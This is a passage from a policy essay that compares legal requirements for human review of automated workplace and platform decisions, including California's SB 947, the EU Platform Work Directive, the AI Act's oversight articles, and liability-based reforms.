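Other reforms give the deployer less discretion than Colorado's presumption does. They specify what a reviewer must do, reserve some decisions for people, or put the main duty on the organisation so that less depends on the reviewer.

### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers employers that use automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss employees. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on a system for such a decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

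When the employer announces the decision, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. She can then ask for a description of her data that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

California's privacy rules exempt a decision that receives a qualifying human review. SB 947 applies to an employer that relies primarily on the software, however good its reviewer is. But an employer that gives the output less weight does not have to corroborate it or give notice, so employers still have a reason to understate the software's role.

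SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a regulator shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then demonstrate that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This is clearer than Colorado's presumption, which a deployer might rebut just by producing some evidence. However, the clause that triggers the shift covers a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissals. The omission looks like a drafting slip, because "deactivation" appears nowhere else in the operative text, but an employer's lawyer could argue that the burden does not shift for dismissals.

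### How the bill changed

SB 947 was Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed his first, SB 7, in October 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed SB 7's ban on using customer ratings as a system's primary input. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), a collection of legislative documents, adds that he wanted to see how well the state's new privacy rules worked before approving another law. Newsom signed SB 947 three months before those rules took effect.

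McNerney dropped the notice before use, the notice to job applicants and the ban on customer ratings. The duties on the reviewer went through several versions:

| | SB 7, vetoed | SB 947, April 2026 | SB 947, July 2026 | SB 947, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review is required if the system... | was the primary basis | assisted the decision | was the primary basis | was the primary basis |
| The reviewer must... | review other evidence | investigate independently | investigate independently | corroborate, possibly with the system's own data |
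| Covers independent contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives workers their own right to sue | No | Yes | No | No |

In *Veto Request*, a letter to Governor Newsom, Republican senator Choi (2025) complained that California's SB 7 applied even "where there is human involvement in a decision". Exempting those decisions would have let an employer escape the bill by appointing a nominal reviewer. When Newsom vetoed it, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for rejecting the bill's "sweeping approach".

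Choi also objected that unions could waive SB 7's requirements in their contracts. SB 947 still allows a waiver if the agreement protects workers from "algorithmic management". A union might use the waiver to negotiate a stricter review than the statute requires, although SB 947 doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

A letter published by the digital rights group EFF (2025) urged Newsom to sign SB 7. It cited reports from Amazon Flex delivery drivers who said they had lost their work because of traffic jams or locked apartment buildings, and from nurses whom staffing apps had deactivated after they missed shifts because of illness. These reports are second-hand and do not show whether anyone reviewed the decisions. People who work through such apps are commonly classed as independent contractors, so the final version of SB 947 would probably not help them unless they could show that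 they were employees.

### What witnesses told the Senate

At a hearing in April 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored both bills, said that no employer should be "rubber stamping" a system's output for the sake of efficiency (CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026)). It cited a survey by the company ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. These figures are evidence that some decisions get no human review, but they don't show how carefully the other managers looked.

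The Teamsters union described cameras in its members' vehicles that wrongly identify a driver as drowsy when he turns to watch someone who may be about to cross the road. The driver then has to defend himself to his employer.

CalChamber said it was not completely opposed to having a human in the loop but was concerned about "when" and "how much". Its witness asked senators to imagine a system that repeatedly reports a worker for driving a forklift too fast. A manager comes to watch and the worker slows down. When the manager leaves, the alerts start again. As CalChamber read the April version, the employer could not discipline the worker because nobody could corroborate the alerts.

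This is a good objection to requiring a manager to see the misconduct in person. The signed version addresses it by letting the reviewer use "data that was collected or used to produce" the output, such as the forklift's recorded speeds. The reviewer may also use other evidence, including personnel files, work product and witness interviews.

The same wording would allow a much weaker review of the drowsy-driver alert. A reviewer who watched the video would see the pedestrian, but the law would also permit a reviewer to check only the head-position readings, which would support the alert because they had produced it.

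The July version would have ruled out the second review. According to an analysis for the Assembly Judiciary Committee, included in CalMatters, a similar version required at least "some other piece of evidence", which was no great burden when somebody's livelihood was at stake. Amendments in August removed that minimum. The Labor Commissioner could still argue that repeating a system's calculation doesn't corroborate it, since "corroborate" ordinarily implies a second source. But she would have to explain why the statute expressly allows the reviewer to use the system's own data.

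### Amazon's Baltimore warehouse

In 2019 Colin Lecher reported in The Verge on a letter from Amazon's lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. The lawyer wrote that Amazon had dismissed hundreds of workers at its Baltimore warehouse for missing productivity targets between August 2017 and September 2018; the company put the number at about 300. Its software tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the process.

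The letter is good evidence of how the system worked, because it came from the company's own lawyer. But he was answering a claim that Amazon had fired someone for legally protected activity, and a supervisor's grudge was less likely to be the cause if the dismissal was automatic. Amazon therefore had a reason to emphasise the automation in its letter and the supervisors in its reply to a journalist. Supervisors could override the system, but that does not show how often they did.

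If the warehouse were in California after July 2027, a supervisor's power to stop an automatic dismissal would not be enough. SB 947 requires the employer to direct somebody to corroborate the decision, and a supervisor who lets it go ahead hasn't done that.

Amazon could respond by having a supervisor open each file, compare the worker's rate with the target and confirm that it was too low. This might take a minute and would arguably satisfy the text of the law, but it would not reveal whether, for example, the worker's scanner had been broken for two days. If the supervisor learned about the scanner, she would have to consider whether the output was misleading, but the law does not require her to ask about such problems.

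Amazon could afford a better review. Reviewing 300 dismissals for 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, spread over more than a year. If Amazon reviewed none of them and each counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $150,000, a small sum for a company of its size.

The employee's notice would not help her tell these two reviews apart, because it must say that a human corroborated the output but need not say how. Under the July version, she could also have asked for the corroborating evidence. Employers had objected that disclosing it could expose confidential interviews and undermine workplace investigations. A summary without witnesses' names might have met that concern, but the final law gives her only a description of her own data.

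### Who would enforce it

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947. An Assembly committee removed workers' right to sue in June 2026, and the August amendments allow, but no longer require, the Commissioner to enforce the law.

The Commissioner's office expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year under the July version, which still covered contractors. It estimated that investigating 285 extra cases would cost about $5.1 million a year, or nearly $18,000 per case, compared with a penalty of $500 per violation. Even with fewer complaints under the final law, the office will be unable to investigate most of them without more money. The Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted that officials would pursue only "the most egregious cases", which would probably not include a one-minute comparison of a worker's rate with a target.

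Employees may also be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them seek penalties on the state's behalf when an employer breaks labour law. CalChamber's witness told the Senate committee that such suits could proceed even without a specific right to sue, while the Judiciary Committee assumed in its analysis that only public officials could bring a case. SB 947 does not mention the Act, so a court may have to decide whether employees can sue under it.

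Senator Dave Cortese gave a different reason at the hearing for requiring a human reviewer. He said a machine can't testify at a disciplinary hearing, but a person can be questioned under oath about what happened and what the data showed. Someone who had signed without looking would have to admit it or lie, as in the insurance cases. This argument is persuasive only if the case reaches the point where the reviewer is questioned under oath.

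Opponents of SB 947 also complained about cost and duplication. Counties and cities said the bill would divert staff from their main work and that their union contracts already let employees appeal. BSA called the bill "yet another framework" on top of the privacy rules. There is some overlap, but only SB 947 requires the employer to arrange a review.

### Decisions only a person may take

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes similar harm. Unlike SB 947, the directive also protects self-employed people.

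This rule would forbid the automatic suspensions for which the Dutch authority fined Uber. Under the GDPR, Uber might argue that its contracts with drivers made automation necessary, but this rule does not allow that defence. Software may still support the decision, however, and the directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. A company could claim that an employee who approves fifty suspensions in a minute has taken fifty decisions. France's 1978 rule for courts was stricter because it prohibited using an automated profile at all.

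Other provisions make that claim harder to defend. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems effectively, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers.

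Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. A platform that closes an account must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. A driver like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam would therefore be owed reasons even if a human had genuinely reviewed the decision. The platform would have to give every driver an explanation, though it could still be a vague one.

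Companies argue that waiting for a person to review a decision can be dangerous. Uber and Lyft told California's Senate that SB 947, which then covered contractors, would weaken safety and fraud protections. CalChamber gave the example of a website that needs to remove a seller of counterfeit goods at once. The objection is serious when a rule covers even temporary suspensions. A platform can meet it by paying reviewers to work at night, but pressure to act within seconds could lead them to approve automated decisions without examining them. A law that allowed a brief automatic block in an emergency, followed by a prompt human decision, might produce better reviews.

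Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state has missed that date, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take the state to court. In the meantime, the driver would have to rely mainly on the GDPR, where the meaning of "solely" is disputed.

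### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a system and the organization that uses it, called the deployer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include recruitment, dismissal, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits.

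Together the two articles should prevent the situation in the Dutch regulator's example, where a manager could see that an alert was wrong but did not know how to change it. They are less useful against overwork. "Support" might include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on an overseer's caseload and does not require the deployer to measure how many errors she catches.

The Act addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it. This may achieve little, since in the European Commission's own experiment an explicit warning did not protect recruiters and bankers from the bias.

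Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on street cameras. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If the second person doesn't know the first one's answer, this resembles the blind second decision that auditors can use to test a review. But both people still know that the software has reported a match. The Act also lets member states exempt police and border authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate.

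A developer can avoid these duties by concluding that its system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The developer makes that assessment itself, much as employers do in New York City. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, so most software that scores applicants should remain covered.

The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, in the same round of reforms in which the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. This is a fair reason to delay Article 14, since a developer has to know what to build, but a weaker one for Article 26, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to train its reviewers and give them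 authority.

### Proof before adoption

Ben Green proposes replacing reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which applies before there are any individual decisions to review. A government agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval.

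An agency planning to use fraud-detection software could first run a trial on several hundred closed cases whose correct answers it knows. Some officials would decide the cases alone, and others would decide them with the software's findings, some of which would be wrong. If the second group failed to correct the wrong findings, the agency could no longer cite human oversight as a reason to trust the software. Michigan's unemployment agency might have learned from such a trial, before it accused anyone, that its officials would leave many false findings uncorrected.

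Green's proposed trial would stop agencies from relying on reviewers who have authority and good intentions but can't tell when the software is wrong, a problem that neither SB 947 nor the Platform Work Directive addresses. Reviews could still deteriorate afterwards. Officials in a trial know they are being watched and have no backlog, so the agency would need to repeat the test under ordinary conditions. The proposal also covers only governments, so it would not apply to Cigna or Amazon.

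*Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 study cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would extend a similar burden to companies. Angelina Wang and colleagues examined 47 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, and argued that developers and deployers should have to show that such tools are not harmful. SB 1248, a California bill introduced in 2026, proposed a smaller step. It would have required state agencies to verify the accuracy of a system's outputs, but not to test the officials who review them. It would also have barred agencies from using an output as the sole basis for refusing someone a service.

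The obvious drawback of Green's plan is delay. While an agency runs trials and waits for approval, its officials go on deciding without the software, and they haven't had to prove that they decide well. If the software would have reduced errors, the delay will harm people. A trial could also underestimate experienced staff. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County seem to have caught errors partly because they had taken the calls themselves, and a trial that uses old files can't easily reproduce that experience.

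Public approval also has weaknesses, since a city council may know no more about error rates than the agency's officials do, and a majority may readily accept a system whose mistakes affect people claiming benefits. Publishing the evidence would at least let outsiders challenge it before the harm occurs.

### Liability whoever decides

A different approach is to hold the organisation responsible for the result, whether or not a person took part. Discrimination law already works largely this way. California regulations in force since October 2025 cover both systems that make employment decisions and systems that help a person make them (CalMatters). An employer therefore can't defend a discriminatory dismissal by showing that a manager approved it.

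American courts are considering whether the software's supplier can be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and others. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software, and declined to distinguish software that makes decisions from people who make them. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

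These laws remove most of the benefit of appointing a nominal reviewer, but only in discrimination cases. A worker dismissed because of a broken scanner has no claim under them unless the fault affected one group more than another. Discrimination by software is also hard for one person to prove, because it may be visible only across many decisions.

The New York AI Act, a bill that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in 2025, would prohibit algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, require independent audits, and allow the state's attorney general and private individuals to sue. A system would not be exempt merely because a person makes the final decision.

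Businesses would probably resist the right to sue more than any other part. The April version of SB 947 included one, and CalChamber and its allies warned that "any misstep would lead to costly litigation for even the smallest of employers". The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against excessive litigation, told senators that the Labor Commissioner should enforce the law instead. The concern about litigation costs is reasonable where a small employer sends a notice late. Legislators could limit private suits to cases in which nobody really reviewed the decision, but an employee may not know whether her case qualifies until she sues.

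Lawsuits can also bring out evidence about nominal review, as the patients' cases against Cigna and UnitedHealth have begun to do. An enforcement office that has the resources for a few hundred investigations a year is unlikely to uncover as much evidence.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such evidence easier to get by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, not for a lost job or a refused loan.
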